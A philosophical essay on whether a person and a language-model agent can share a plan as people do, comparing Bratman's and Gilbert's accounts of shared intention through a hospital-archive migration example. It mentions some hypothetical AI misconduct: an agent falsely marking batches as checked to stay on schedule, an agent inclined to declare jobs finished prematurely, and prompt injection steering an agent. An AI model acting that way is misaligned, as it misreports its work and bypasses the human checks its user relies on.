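# Can a human and an AI agent share a plan when the AI's intentions may change?

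## What it means to share a plan, and how an AI agent's intentions can change

Two people share a plan when they intend to do something together and have partly worked out who does what, leaving the rest to settle as they go. An AI agent is a program that carries out multi-step tasks for someone. It is usually built around a language model, a system that has learned from vast amounts of text how to continue a text. People now work with such agents for days or weeks at a stretch. They cannot inspect how the agent arrives at its actions, and its developer may change it before the work ends. It is an open question whether a person and such an agent can share a plan as two people can, or whether they only coordinate.

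Suppose Ana, who manages a hospital's records, has to move its archive to a new database. She and an AI agent agree on how to do the work, which will take several weeks. The agent will copy the records in batches, and Ana will check a sample of each batch. The old database will stay on until she has checked the last one. Ana and the agent put off deciding how to handle patients who appear twice in the archive under different spellings. The work is going well when the developer retrains the agent by training its underlying model further, which changes how the model responds. The agent's first message the next morning looks the same as before. What did Ana and the agent have on the first day, and what is left of it after the retraining?

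### Coordinating, delegating and sharing

People can act side by side, and even end up in the same place, without doing anything together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* retells an example from the philosopher John Searle, in which people in a park all run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. Searle then imagines dancers who make exactly the same movements as part of a performance. Since the movements are the same, he concludes that the dancers act jointly because of something internal, their intentions. If he is right, we could not tell from a log of the agent's actions alone whether it shared a plan with Ana. Philosophers who understand intention through action, rather than as a state of mind, may reject Searle's conclusion.

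Strategic coordination takes more than running for the same shelter, but people can coordinate this way without acting together. Two strangers on a crowded pavement each adjust their pace to what they expect the other to do, and each knows that the other is doing the same. *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (Bratman, 2008) adapts a case from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert in which you and I walk down Fifth Avenue together while a Stranger walks alongside at about our speed. We all avoid bumping into one another. Each of us may be doing the best he can given what the others do, which game theorists call an equilibrium, and all three may know this about one another. Still, only you and I are walking together. I would ask where you were going if you turned into a side street, but I would think nothing of it if the Stranger did.

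Someone who runs a washing machine is using a tool. She picks the programme, and the machine runs it without having to decide anything else. Delegation involves handing over decisions as well as work. A couple who ask a caterer to handle their wedding dinner, for example, leave many of the decisions about the food to the caterer. According to *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegation to AI agents fails, people who delegate to agents also give up considerable authority over how to do the task, which opens new ways for the agent to depart from what they expected. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of people's preferences about agents, distinguishes delegation from taking a machine's advice, where the human still decides, and notes that most research on trust in AI has looked at advice. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation more strictly, requiring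 that responsibility and accountability pass along with authority and that both sides be clear about roles, limits and intent.

Even delegation of that demanding sort does not seem to require a shared plan. The caterer can do everything the couple ordered without caring how the evening turns out. Two neighbours who decide to build a fence between their gardens do share a plan. Each intends that they build it, each has taken on some of the steps, and they have left some things undecided, such as what to do about the tree root near the gate. If the posts turn out to be too short, both of them have a problem. Philosophers call the core of this a shared intention, meaning whatever makes it true that *we* intend to do something together, beyond each of us intending a part. Bratman builds it from individuals' interlocking intentions, while Gilbert bases it on a commitment that the parties create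 together and that none can cancel alone. A shared plan is a shared intention plus a partly worked-out division of steps.

Ana's arrangement looks like the neighbours' plan, including the open questions. It also looks a lot like delegation, since the archive is her responsibility and she can give the agent orders. This may matter because Bratman restricts his account to small groups in which nobody has authority over anyone else, such as a duet but not an orchestra with a conductor.

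### What an intention does

An intention, in Bratman's conception, is a commitment to act that guides later planning and that its holder normally keeps unless there is reason to reconsider. *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman, 1992) gives the example of a flight home to San Francisco on Sunday. Once Bratman intends to take it, he no longer considers whether to fly on Sunday, but he has to decide how to get from the hotel to the airport. He also intends to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules out the afternoon limousine before comparing any prices. He weighs speed against cost only for the remaining options, a cab and a bus.

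A planner does not have to work everything out at the start. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman (2022) describes a plan to visit his sister in Boston next month. The plan gives him reason to buy a ticket now, but he can decide later how to get from the airport to her house. Ana can likewise leave the duplicate patients for later, but only because she trusts that she and the agent will deal with them in time.

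Desires differ from intentions because a person can rationally want to play basketball today and to finish a paper today, knowing there is time for only one. Bratman (1984) points out in *Two Faces of Intention* that someone who *intended* both would be making a mistake. Predictions also differ from intentions. Bratman imagines believing that he will offend someone at a party because he is awkward. This belief does not lead him to look for ways to offend anyone. Nor does it count against staying at home, as an intention to go to the party would, because he can revise the belief.

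The same contrast applies to the archive. Ana can predict that the agent will copy the next batch, and she may well be right. But her prediction does not give the agent anything that would rule out actions that interfere with the copying.

Intentions are also stable, up to a point. Suppose someone has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds at the door that the tickets cost more than she expected. A fresh comparison might now favour the concert, but thinking it through again takes time, and she has already arranged her evening around the theatre. For Bratman, she can reasonably go in if she would gain less by changing her mind than she would lose by reopening the question, even though she would have chosen the concert had she started from scratch. People mostly rely on habits about what to reconsider instead of calculating this, and Bratman judges those habits by their long-run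 results. But if the theatregoer learns that the performance has been cancelled, she has to reconsider straight away.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention reports that some philosophers reject this picture. In their view, the supposed demands for consistent and coherent intentions are a myth, and there are only reasons for and against particular actions. This dispute probably makes little difference to Ana, who needs the agent to act in a settled way whether or not rationality demands it. The entry also raises the worry that someone who resists reconsidering an intention could be insensitive to moral reasons that turn up later. In Ana's case, if a fault began to corrupt patient records, an agent that kept to the schedule would be a worse partner than one that stopped.

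*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned the theory into a design for an artificial agent that represents beliefs, desires and intentions separately. A filter screens out options that conflict with the agent's current plans, and an override mechanism readmits some of them if they meet conditions set by the designer. An override that is too sensitive makes the agent reconsider its plans at every surprise, so the plans no longer save it any work, while one that is not sensitive enough lets the agent carry on regardless of what has happened. An engineer could, in principle, find out what such an agent intended by looking up its current plans.

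### How a language-model agent works

Nothing in a language-model agent corresponds so neatly to an intention. The agent is built around a model, and what the model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers set by training that determine how it responds to its input. That input, called the context, is the text the model has when it acts, including instructions, conversation and retrieved notes. From the context, the model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The program picks a fragment according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

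The model itself retains nothing from one exchange to the next, so it will not recall an earlier commitment unless someone puts that commitment back into the context. Perrier and Bennett (2025) call this statelessness in *Position*, a paper arguing that language-model agents are not agents in the normal sense. Outside memory gets around the problem by storing the agent's notes in a file or database and returning the relevant ones to the context when the agent needs them. Storing a note does not change the model's weights, so Perrier and Bennett regard memory as just another form of context.

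The remaining part is the software that runs the model, which engineers call the harness or the scaffolding. It sends the context to the model and reads the output. If the output contains a command, such as one to copy the next five hundred records, the software executes it, adds the result to the context and calls the model again.

The agent's intention to keep the old database on until Ana's last check consists partly of a line of text in its notes and partly of a disposition, a standing tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. This disposition depends on the model's weights, which make it tend to act on a line like that when it appears in the context. Both parts are necessary, because a note that the model tended to ignore would not be a commitment, and even a model that reliably follows its notes cannot follow one that is missing from its context. Perrier and Bennett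 hold that these agents have no mental states in any traditional sense, only a trail of outputs from which observers infer something resembling a state of mind. One can leave that question open and speak of *apparent* intentions, patterns in the agent's conduct that function as intentions.

### Five ways the apparent intentions can change

The simplest cause is a new instruction. If Ana writes that the cardiology files should go first, the agent's plan changes and she knows why. But other people can also write into the agent's context. The hospital's IT department might add a rule against copying at night, and the developer may have included instructions that Ana never sees. Perrier and Bennett also mention prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads while working steers it as an instruction would. Ana may not learn of these changes until the agent does something she did not ask for,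 and she may never learn of them.

The agent can also lose the text that carried the plan, because long jobs do not fit into one context. Engineers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in a blog post quoted by the technology site VentureBeat that long-running agents work in separate sessions and each new session "begins with no memory of what came before". An Anthropic guide for developers covers three techniques for coping with this: compaction, which shortens a long conversation; clearing, which drops bulky material that the agent can fetch again; and memory, which stores what has to survive between sessions. Each involves choosing what to keep. If a summary keeps "check every batch" but leaves out the line about the old database, the agent will act differently in the final week.

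Text can also lose its influence without disappearing. Anthropic describes a gradual decline in which models remain highly capable with long contexts but may retrieve information from them less precisely. The software and whoever configured it cause this kind of change, usually without anyone deciding to drop that particular commitment. Ana would probably notice the loss through something like the agent repeating a question she answered in the first week, and she could repair it by answering again.

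Chance is another source of change. Because the program picks each fragment partly at random, two runs from an identical context can diverge, and an early difference can affect everything that follows. Nobody causes the particular outcome, although engineers can reduce the randomness, with mixed results according to Perrier and Bennett. Ana would hardly notice, since she sees only one run. It is debatable whether the agent's intentions have changed here. Suppose it would merge duplicate patient records in nine runs out of ten and ask Ana about them in the tenth. Its disposition to merge nine times in ten is the same in every run, and only the plan it settles on differs.

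Small differences in wording can also change what an agent sets out to do. These changes belong with those caused by new instructions rather than those caused by chance, though the person who rephrased her request may not realise that she has given a new instruction. None of this means that agents are erratic most of the time. Perrier and Bennett argue from how the models work and report no measurements of their own, and they discuss the objection that responses are not usually wildly chaotic. They propose that developers measure how consistent an agent stays over time, before, during and after deployment.

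Retraining changes the model's weights but leaves the context as it was. The developer may retrain the model for reasons unrelated to hospital archives. The line about the old database is still in the notes, but the model may now treat it as less important, or treat an automatic test as the last check. Ana may hear of the retraining if the developer announces it. Otherwise she can only go by the agent's conduct, which may look the same for weeks, until a situation comes up where the old and new weights lead to different actions. The duplicate patients could be the first such situation. Repeating the instruction repairs a lost context, but it may not help here, because retraining has changed how the model responds to instructions.

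Finally, the developer or the hospital can replace the model with another version that has its own weights. Ana may be slightly more likely to notice this than retraining, because the screen may show a version number, though a product can keep its name through several models. Versions can differ in habits that matter for long jobs. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would finish tasks prematurely as it neared its context limit, and that engineers added context resets to the software to deal with this. The post uses this example to show that software encodes assumptions about a model that can become outdated as models improve. Ana's notes and the agent's software might therefore be unchanged after a replacement but work poorly with the new model. It is a separate question whether a retrained or replaced agent is still the party she made the arrangement with.

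### Opacity and instability

The agent may be opaque, meaning that nobody, including Ana, can reliably tell what it is disposed to do from its inner workings or its own reports. Separately, it may be unstable, meaning that its dispositions change.

An agent can be opaque even if it is entirely stable. An agent whose weights, software and notes never change may have been disposed all along to delete the older of two duplicate entries every time. Ana would not have learned this by looking inside the agent, and she discovers it when the first duplicate comes up. Perrier and Bennett write that nobody can reliably identify agent-like behaviour in a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it works, so observers have to rely mainly on the whole system's output.

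A simple script can be unstable without being opaque. Suppose a short script copies the records, and a colleague changes what it does each Friday and shows Ana the new version. She can read every line, so she always knows what it will do next.

Opacity and instability need different remedies. Testing helps when the agent is opaque but stable, because what Ana learns from each test will still be true tomorrow. If the agent is unstable, she needs advance notice of changes or a commitment from the developer to keep the present version running. That commitment would not make the weights any easier to read. If someone found a method for reading dispositions, Ana could see what had changed, but the developer could still change them.

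When an agent is both opaque and unstable, each problem makes the other harder to manage. People who cannot see a partner's intentions usually judge it by its record, and Ana has a run of good batches. But those batches are evidence about the weights that produced them. How much she can learn from them about the retrained agent depends on how much the retraining changed, and she cannot find that out by inspecting the agent either.

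## What philosophers say a shared intention requires

To work out what the retraining took away, Ana needs to know what she and the agent had before it. She intended to move the archive and the agent was disposed to help, but a shared intention requires more than two separate intentions, and philosophers disagree about what else is needed. Bratman thinks the individual intentions must be connected in certain ways, while Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, thinks the partners need a joint commitment. The two debated the question at a symposium in 2021 and then wrote short replies to each other. One of Gilbert's objections was that Bratman's account leaves partners too free to change their minds.

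### Five conditions for intending something together

Bratman begins with what a shared intention does for people. One person's plan to visit Boston organises what she does over the coming weeks. Similarly, a shared intention coordinates two people's actions and further planning, and gives them a framework for bargaining over the details. Bratman looks for a set of individual intentions that would do all this, and he assembles it from five building blocks, using the example of a trip to Boston that you and I take together.

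Bratman's first condition is that each of us intends that *we* travel to Boston together. "Travel together" has a thin meaning here that would also fit two people who happen to be on the same plane, because otherwise his account of acting together would be circular. Intending only to do one's own part is not enough. In *Massively Shared Agency*, Shapiro (2011) gives the example of a dinner for which he intends to make the side dish and his wife intends to bake the dessert. If that is all they intend, neither is under any pressure to make sure that someone cooks the main course.

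Each of us also intends that we travel partly because the other intends it. I could get us both to Boston by throwing you into the boot of my car, but your intention would play no part in getting us there.

The third building block concerns sub-plans, the smaller plans each of us has for carrying out the larger one. Each of us intends that our sub-plans mesh, meaning that it is possible to carry out both. If two people intend to paint a house together, but one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple, their sub-plans do not mesh. It is also not enough for the work to get done. Shapiro imagines that his partner wants to deglaze a pan with water, and that he secretly fills her measuring cup with wine. They both cook, and she cooks willingly, but not in the way she planned. Bratman adds that each of us intends to stay responsive to what the other does and plans along the way. He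 concedes that few travellers have all this consciously in mind. It may show only in their habits, as when someone thinks "oh darn it" on noticing that he has let the other down.

The next condition is persistence interdependence, which means that my intention is set to last, other things equal, if and only if yours does. Bratman gives three possible reasons for this. The trip may be no fun alone, we may need each other's help to board the plane, or we may have exchanged promises, so that each of us is morally obliged to continue as long as the other does.

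Finally, all of this is largely out in the open. Each of us can know it from the evidence available to us.

Bratman offers these five conditions as sufficient for a shared intention, but not as necessary. He claims that two rational people who meet all five will normally act together, but he allows that other psychological mechanisms could have the same effect. So if Ana's agent fails one of the conditions, she and the agent may still share an intention, but Bratman's argument does not establish that they do.

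Ludwig, a sympathetic critic, would drop some of Bratman's conditions. In *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, a commentary on Bratman's 2014 book, he imagines people who attempt something together when a great deal is at stake. They doubt that they will succeed and that their intentions depend on one another to persist. The intentions are in fact independent, but they happen to last, and the attempt succeeds. It seems odd to deny that these people acted together intentionally. Ludwig concludes that persistence interdependence helps to keep a shared intention stable but is not part of what makes it shared. He remarks that the conditions would still be sufficient if one added that everyone has to wear an orange hat, so their being sufficient does not show that each is necessary.

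If Ludwig is right, Ana and the agent could share an intention even if nothing tied the agent's intention to hers. That would do little to reassure Ana, who has several weeks of work ahead and is worried that the agent's intention may change.

### How one person can intend what two people do

Bratman also uses persistence interdependence to answer an objection to the first building block of his theory. When I intend to lift my end of a sofa, I treat the question of whether I will as settled. Velleman (1997), in *How To Share An Intention*, asked how each of two people could settle that *they* will lift it. If you can still decide whether to lift your end, I have not settled whether we will lift the sofa. An employer can intend what "we" will do because she can decide for her staff, but two equals cannot each decide for the other. The theory seemed to Velleman to require "more discretion than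 there is to go around".

Bratman replies with a case in which I know that you will keep your intention to travel if I keep mine, and drop it if I drop mine. I can then be fairly confident that if I go on intending that we travel, you will too, and we will go. My intention therefore makes the difference to whether we travel, even though you keep control of yours. You can reason the same way about me. Velleman added a footnote to his paper saying that this reply convinced him, and that he would now make only the weaker objection that talk of "we" intentions restates the problem before anyone has solved it.

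Roth (2014), in *Prediction, Authority, and Entitlement in Shared Activity*, doubts that prediction can play so large a role in shared intention. He criticizes a strategy that he describes as inspired by Bratman's view but not identical to it. Roth argues that someone who is deciding what to do is limited in how far she can stand back and predict what she will do. But if your intention depends on mine, predicting yours requires predicting mine, which is what I am still trying to decide. He proposes instead that partners sometimes have the authority to settle what the other is to do, and that one person can act directly on another's intention without first predicting anything.

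The answer to Velleman works only if each partner has good reason to be confident about how the other will respond. Ana's practical difficulty is that she has to base that confidence on the behavior of an AI whose workings she can't see.

Other philosophers explain sharing by a special attitude instead of by links between ordinary ones. John Searle holds that people who act together have "we-intentions", which exist in the heads of individuals but do not reduce to intentions about what each will do. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how little this requires of the partner. If I think I am helping you push your stalled car, I have the we-intention even if you are only stretching your calves before a run, or if I am hallucinating and nobody is there. Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller had proposed a definition that uses only ordinary intentions and beliefs. Each member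 intends to do her share, believes that the conditions for success hold, and believes that the members mutually believe this. Searle replied with the example of business graduates who have read Adam Smith and who each pursue their own profit as their share in helping humanity. They fit the definition without cooperating. In Tuomela's later work, participants intend in the "we-mode", which involves reasons that the whole group shares. As Bratman notes in *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together*, he and Gilbert both think that Searle leaves out the practical ties between participants (Bratman, 2022). The omission matters in Ana's case, because she could keep a we-intention of Searle's kind no matter what the developer had done to the agent.

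### Commitments that neither party can cancel alone

José is walking to the bank with Marta and suddenly stops. Marta can demand an explanation, tell him to keep walking, or rebuke him ("What are you doing?"). A bystander who sees the same thing has no standing to do so. If José instead says that he is going home, Marta may feel that he should have asked her first. Gilbert thinks any account of acting together has to explain these reactions, and that the concepts Bratman uses are not enough to explain them.

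Gilbert's explanation starts from individual decisions. In *Joint Commitment* (2015), Sophia decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso and then absent-mindedly walks the other way. When she notices, she criticises herself. She is right to, even if she chose the cafe on a whim, because by deciding she committed herself. But she made the commitment alone and can cancel it alone by changing her mind.

A joint commitment is one that two or more people impose on themselves together. In the basic case, each openly expresses readiness to be committed with the other, and it is common knowledge between them that both have done so. For example, it is enough for Bob to say "Shall we dance?" and Lily to reply "Yes! Let's". The parties do not have to make an agreement. Gilbert (2009), in *Shared intention and personal intentions*, describes Isobel telling Jake and Kirsten to go to London together. Jake and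 Kirsten exchange pleased glances and start working out the details, and from then on they share an intention to go.

The participants are committed to acting "as a body". Gilbert means that their separate actions should together resemble, as far as possible, those of a single agent with the goal they share, which does not require a group mind.

Since Bob and Lily made the commitment together, neither can cancel it without the other. Making it together also gives each of them the standing to demand that the other keep it and to rebuke the other for breaking it. Marta is a co-author of the commitment José is breaking, so when she tells him to keep walking, she is demanding something that is in a sense hers. Gilbert distinguishes having this standing from being morally justified in using it. Two people committed to a wicked project have the standing to demand each other's help, though they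 should neither demand it nor give it. A robber with a gun has no standing to demand what he asks for, though he may get it.

The rule against cancelling alone has exceptions, and several of them resemble Ana's situation. Patty joins Fred on Fifth Avenue, and both understand that they are walking together only as long as it suits them both, so Patty can stop whenever she likes. One party can also make it clear at the start that she will let the other withdraw on request. Gilbert treats incapacity as a somewhat special case, in which someone who cannot go on just says so and the appropriate response is to acknowledge it. The parties can also agree to leave decisions to one of them, as when Jane tells her husband Tom, "You decide where we go."

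Even with these exceptions, some find the rule too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a weaker one, which Roth proposed in 2004. Each participant could have the authority to revise or drop the intention alone when circumstances change, and the others would have to go along unless they thought a mistake had been made. This seems to suit the archive better, because if the agent discovers that copying is corrupting records, Ana would want it to stop without waiting for her concurrence.

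Bratman makes a more basic objection. He agrees that partners usually have obligations to each other, but thinks these are mostly the familiar moral ones that come from promising or from encouraging someone to rely on you, and that some partners have none. For example, two admirers of the novelist Ayn Rand, who preached self-interest, may sing a duet after each has told the other that there are "no obligations". In an earlier paper, Bratman credits Daniel Markovitz with observing that such cases resemble "employment at will" in American law, under which either side can end the job at any time. Bratman also imagines one participant in ethnic cleansing insisting that another may not leave without his permission. He calls such a claim "bluff", a word he takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. If the other participant left without warning, it would be a surprise, but that alone would not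 make it wrong.

### The quarrel over stability

In her reply to Bratman's lecture, Gilbert tells a story about a customer called Dee, who wants to buy some human-like creatures. They should be able to carry a heavy table up the steps to her house, play string quartets and, in their free time, play nicely together. Two firms bid for the order.

In a thought experiment, Dee compares creatures offered by two firms. The Bratman firm's creatures have his five building blocks. Dee notices that each creature's intention will last only if the other's does, yet each creature keeps control over its own intentions. People cancel ordinary intentions all the time, so either these are not ordinary intentions or they may be unstable. One creature might come to prefer another activity and leave. The firm offers to add a moral sense but cannot guarantee the results, since a creature might adopt a philosophy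 like Ayn Rand's. The Gilbert firm's creatures can understand and make joint commitments. They know that they cannot cancel such a commitment alone and that quitting exposes them to rebuke. Dee worries that they will be unhappy and scold one another, but she chooses them after the firm assures her that they will often help a partner who falls behind instead.

The objection does identify a gap, because persistence interdependence makes each intention depend on the other but gives neither any further support. If I drop my intention, you are set to drop yours too, so the dependence can spread a loss of intention as easily as it spreads confidence. Roth finds a similar weakness in a proposal he attributes to Velleman, on which each partner intends that they walk so long as the other intends likewise. He compares this to intending to give someone $1,000 so long as one does not snap one's fingers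 in the next minute. Anyone who wants to keep the money can snap their fingers. In the same way, I can get out of our walk by dropping my intention, since you will then drop yours and the condition on mine will fail.

Bratman's theory handles this problem better than Velleman's, because its partners intend the joint activity outright. For Bratman, a planner who drops an intention for no reason can be criticized as irrational, whatever the partner does next. It also helps if the partners depend on each other for a good reason. If we need each other to board the plane, I have a standing reason to keep going. But neither the criticism nor the need would stop a creature that found something it liked better, and Dee asked for a safeguard against that.

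It is less clear that Dee gets it from the other firm. Gilbert says that a joint commitment binds people more firmly than a personal decision "from a normative point of view". Someone who quits is then breaking a commitment that is still in force. Whether agents stay for that reason depends on how much they care about breaking commitments, and Dee is trusting the manufacturer to have made its agents care.

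Bratman's own reply, *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together*, appeared in the same issue of the journal. It answers Gilbert's lecture, not the story about the firms, so it addresses the stability objection only indirectly. Bratman distinguishes what acting together is from what people who act together normally owe one another, and he accuses Gilbert of building the second into the first. He uses one of her examples, in which Marta and José have agreed to walk to the bank but both are insincere. She plans to pick a quarrel halfway, and he plans to complain about his knee. Gilbert holds that they still have the collective goal of getting to the bank, because a joint commitment does not consist of personal goals. Bratman replies that their actual intentions would explain why the walk broke down, not why it succeeded. They may well deserve criticism for the agreement they made, but he denies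 that whatever makes them open to criticism is also what moves people to act together.

This seems right for prediction. Someone who wants to know whether José will reach the bank should ask about his intentions. But Marta may also want to know what she can say to him when he stops, and his private plans matter much less for that question.

### Intentions that a third party can remove

Neither philosopher discusses retraining, so applying their theories to Ana's agent extends them to a new case. It also means assuming, for the sake of argument, that a machine can be a party to a shared intention and that its apparent intentions can stand in for intentions.

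Before the retraining, Ana and the agent could come close to meeting Bratman's conditions. Whether they do depends largely on how the agent responds when Ana has trouble. If she falls behind with her samples, it might slow down the copying or offer to prepare the next sample for her, as a partner who intended that *they* move the archive would. An agent that intended only its own part would go on filling the new database with unchecked batches. An agent that marked batches as checked to keep the project on schedule would be worse, because it would bypass Ana's part in the plan, much like putting her in the boot of the car. How the two plan to handle the duplicate patients will show whether their sub-plans mesh. The sub-plans need not mesh perfectly; Ludwig describes Sue and Jake, who paint a house together even though they misunderstood where each of them was to start.

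Persistence interdependence holds in a qualified sense. If Ana abandons the project, the agent will stop. If the agent drops out, Ana will still want her archive moved, but she can no longer intend that the two of them move it. Shapiro considers a similar reply on Bratman's behalf, about three friends who plan a party. If one backs out, the other two may well go ahead, but they have to form a new intention to give the party as a pair.

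The developer can remove the agent's intention at any time, but in one sense the intention is still plainly "set to persist". An alarm clock set for seven is set for seven even though anyone in the house could change it. Human intentions are also vulnerable to outside causes, such as a stroke or a new drug, and nobody concludes that people never intend anything. Bratman's phrase "other things equal" leaves room for such accidents.

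The condition leaves less room for changes that happen on a schedule, because it is supposed to let each partner be confident that the other will continue if she does. Suppose the developer retrains the model every week, and each round has a 95 per cent chance of preserving the agent's disposition about the old database. If the rounds are independent, the disposition has about a 74 per cent chance of lasting six weeks, even if Ana does her part. At 99 per cent a round, the chance would be about 94 per cent, and she could plan on it. An intention can therefore qualify even if someone is able to remove it, unless removal before the work is finished is too likely, and there is no sharp line for how likely is too likely.

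Third parties can disrupt a joint plan without changing the participants' shared goal. If an airline cancels our flight to Boston, you and I still intend to go, so we start looking at trains. Retraining, however, can remove the intention that would have led the agent to look for another way.

Bratman would not count anything that happens during retraining as a change of mind, because the agent has not reopened any question it had settled. Losing an intention this way is more like forgetting it than reconsidering it, and it does not make the agent irrational or fickle. If the developer trains a copy while the old version keeps working for Ana, the old version may be acting on the plan right up to the switch.

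If the agent's disposition survived, the structure of intentions is unchanged afterwards, except that Ana has weaker evidence for it. If it did not survive, there are no longer two intentions to interlock. Ana would drop her own intention if she knew the agent's had lapsed, but she doesn't know, so she goes on sampling batches and leaving decisions for later, as one does with a partner. The requirement that things be out in the open is the building block that has failed her most directly.

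### When the disposition goes and the commitment stays

Gilbert's theory gives a different result. In its first message, the agent offers to keep the old database on until Ana has checked the last batch, and she accepts. If both messages count as open expressions of readiness, the two have a joint commitment. Ana can have the right to call off the work within a joint commitment, because Gilbert allows background understandings under which one party may withdraw. She can also have the right to set the order of the files, which resembles Tom's right to decide where he and Jane go.

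The developer is not a party to the commitment, so it cannot cancel the commitment on the agent's behalf, just as a stranger could not release José from walking to the bank. Retraining the agent therefore does not rescind the commitment, which remains in force during the switch.

Gilbert's discussion of Marta and José suggests that the joint commitment still stands even if the retrained agent has no disposition to honour it. Marta and José remain committed while both are scheming against the goal, so a joint commitment can exist without any present inclination to fulfil it. If the agent now tends to treat an automatic test as the last check, it is in José's position, and Ana may tell it that they had agreed otherwise. She would be holding the agent to their existing commitment, not making a new request.

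The case changes if retraining removes more than an inclination. According to Gilbert, joint commitments motivate people partly because each party knows that she is under a constraint, that she cannot lift it alone, and that the others may rebuke her. José understands all this even as he fakes a bad knee. A retrained agent that gave no weight to an earlier agreement, even with the note in front of it, would be more like someone who has become unable to continue. Gilbert says that others should simply acknowledge incapacity, but she does not say whether the commitment then lapses or remains in force with nobody able to fulfil it. The distinction makes little difference to Ana, because a rebuke will not keep the old database running in either case.

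Dee's creatures resemble Ana's agent in that they are manufactured and, as Gilbert mentions, their owner will decide what joint commitments they enter into. But Dee only gives them tasks. She does not send one back to the factory to have its grasp of commitment adjusted when it is halfway up the steps with the table. If she did, the creature at the other end would be left holding the table alone and would have every right to complain.

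Ana therefore needs both theories. She can use Bratman's conditions to identify the facts that bear on whether the old database will still be on in the final week. A joint commitment would entitle her to object if the database is off, but it would not help her predict this, and she might be able to object only to a system that is no longer disposed to listen. She may have a better complaint against the developer, but it would have to rest on a separate commitment, because the developer never joined in the one to move the archive.

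### Captains, conductors and developers

Bratman's theory excludes school trips led by a teacher and language lessons in which the teacher guides a novice, as it does the orchestra with a conductor, because he wants to explain how people can organise themselves when each has a say and none can decide for the others. Where one person can decide for the rest, there is a simpler explanation of why everyone does the same thing. In his later lecture, Bratman notes that someone who controls how another person acts can for that reason intend that the other act that way, with no need for interdependence.

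Ana can give the agent orders, so the theory does not seem to cover them. Shapiro argues that it can be extended. He imagines friends sailing from New York to Nova Scotia. On their last voyage they could not coordinate in storms or decide whether to stop in Maine, so this time they appoint a captain. It would be strange to say that they sailed together on the first trip but not on the second. The captain still needs everyone's sub-plans to mesh, but she can now achieve this by giving orders as well as by bargaining. Shapiro defines her authority through two matching intentions. She intends the crew to adopt her orders as sub-plans and revise their other plans to fit, and they intend to do so, which means that a sailor who ignores an order acts against his own intention.

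Ana could be such a captain. When she tells the agent to do the cardiology files first, her instruction enters its context and the agent revises its plan. A captain's order works only through the sailor's intention to follow orders, and the sailor can refuse it if the captain has gone mad. The developer, however, can use retraining to change the agent's disposition to follow orders, and the agent doesn't have to intend to go along with the change. Shapiro's extension therefore covers Ana's authority but not the developer's.

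José's manager can also move him off a project, but José will still know what he promised Marta. He can warn her, apologise, and tell whoever takes over about the awkward parts of the job. The retrained agent may have the same notes as before and no sign that it now reads them differently. In that case, it cannot warn Ana about the change.

The situation would be even worse if Ana could retrain the agent herself. Whenever they disagreed about duplicate patients, she could alter the agent until it agreed. Their sub-plans would mesh, and she could truthfully say that the work went ahead by way of the agent's intention. But she would have produced that intention herself, and she would have nobody to bargain with. Bratman says that a partner whose intention depends on mine still controls it, but an agent that Ana could rewrite at will would not have that control. As things stand, the developer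 holds the power to retrain, so only the agent's side of the plan can be revised from outside, and Ana cannot be sure that the developer knows the plan exists.

A less demanding arrangement may suit a human and an AI agent. Shapiro describes a householder who separately hires two painters, Baker and Charlie, one to scrape off the old paint and the other to put on the new. When Charlie says he is quitting, Baker doesn't mind, because he will be paid either way. Baker never intended that *they* paint the house. Yet if Charlie changes his mind and finishes the job, Shapiro thinks the two have painted it together. He thinks they share a plan because the householder designed it for them and each accepts it, which means doing his own part and letting the other do his. Shapiro uses "shared plan" more loosely than this report does, since his painters have no shared intention.

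If the agent would go on copying after Ana stopped checking, it is in Baker's position. She could still write the plan down in enough detail that a worker with no interest in the outcome could follow it, including what to do about the duplicates and when to turn off the old database. A retrained agent would then have to accept its part but would not have to care whether the archive got moved. But Ana would have to settle in advance the questions she had hoped to work out with the agent.

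## Whether an AI agent can be a party to a shared plan

Even if Ana writes everything down, she may still wonder whether there is anyone to share the plan with. Bratman and Gilbert wrote about people, and several philosophers and computer scientists think a language-model agent is the wrong kind of thing to take a person's place, regardless of how its developer later changes it.

### Partners of similar status

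Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023), in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, object to the word "collaboration" for human work with AI. As they understand it, collaborators have similar status, or at least behave as if they did, and are capable of comparable forms of intentional action, moral agency or moral responsibility. They argue that current AI systems fall short of this. A machine may have considerable freedom to choose means, but at least one human always chooses its ends, and that human's interests may differ from those of the person working with it. They call this relationship heteronomy, or rule by another. At work, the employer will usually own and operate the AI "co-worker", and they worry that friendly language hides this. By contrast, Bieber and Unruh (2025) call AI agents that form plans and act in the workplace "artificial colleagues".

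The requirement of similar status looks too strong. A grandfather and a five-year-old can bake a cake together, though nobody would hold them equally responsible for an accident. Schmidt and Loidolt (2023), in *Interacting with Machines*, point out that we also partner with animals, for example in farm work. The phrase "behave as if" weakens the requirement, but then an agent that negotiated sensibly with Ana about the duplicate patients might meet it.

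The objection from heteronomy, that someone else sets the agent's ends, is harder to dismiss. A bricklayer working on a hospital wing also pursues an end that someone else chose, but he took the job for his own reasons, he can quit, and nobody at the firm can change overnight what he cares about. The agent took up Ana's goal because its training disposes it to take up users' goals, and the developer can train it to give that goal less weight. A developer that wanted to advertise quick results might, without thinking of Ana, produce an agent that is more inclined to declare a job finished. So when Ana counts on the agent to care about the old database, she is also counting on her interests and the developer's to agree. This does not show that she and the agent cannot share a plan.

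### Owning a commitment

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues more directly that a language model cannot be committed to anything. He holds that an agent can be morally responsible only if it can bear commitments, which requires states that mean something to the agent itself and the ability to take its actions as its own. An agent with both has the kind of free will that responsibility requires. He argues that language models have neither, and concludes that moral responsibility stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions.

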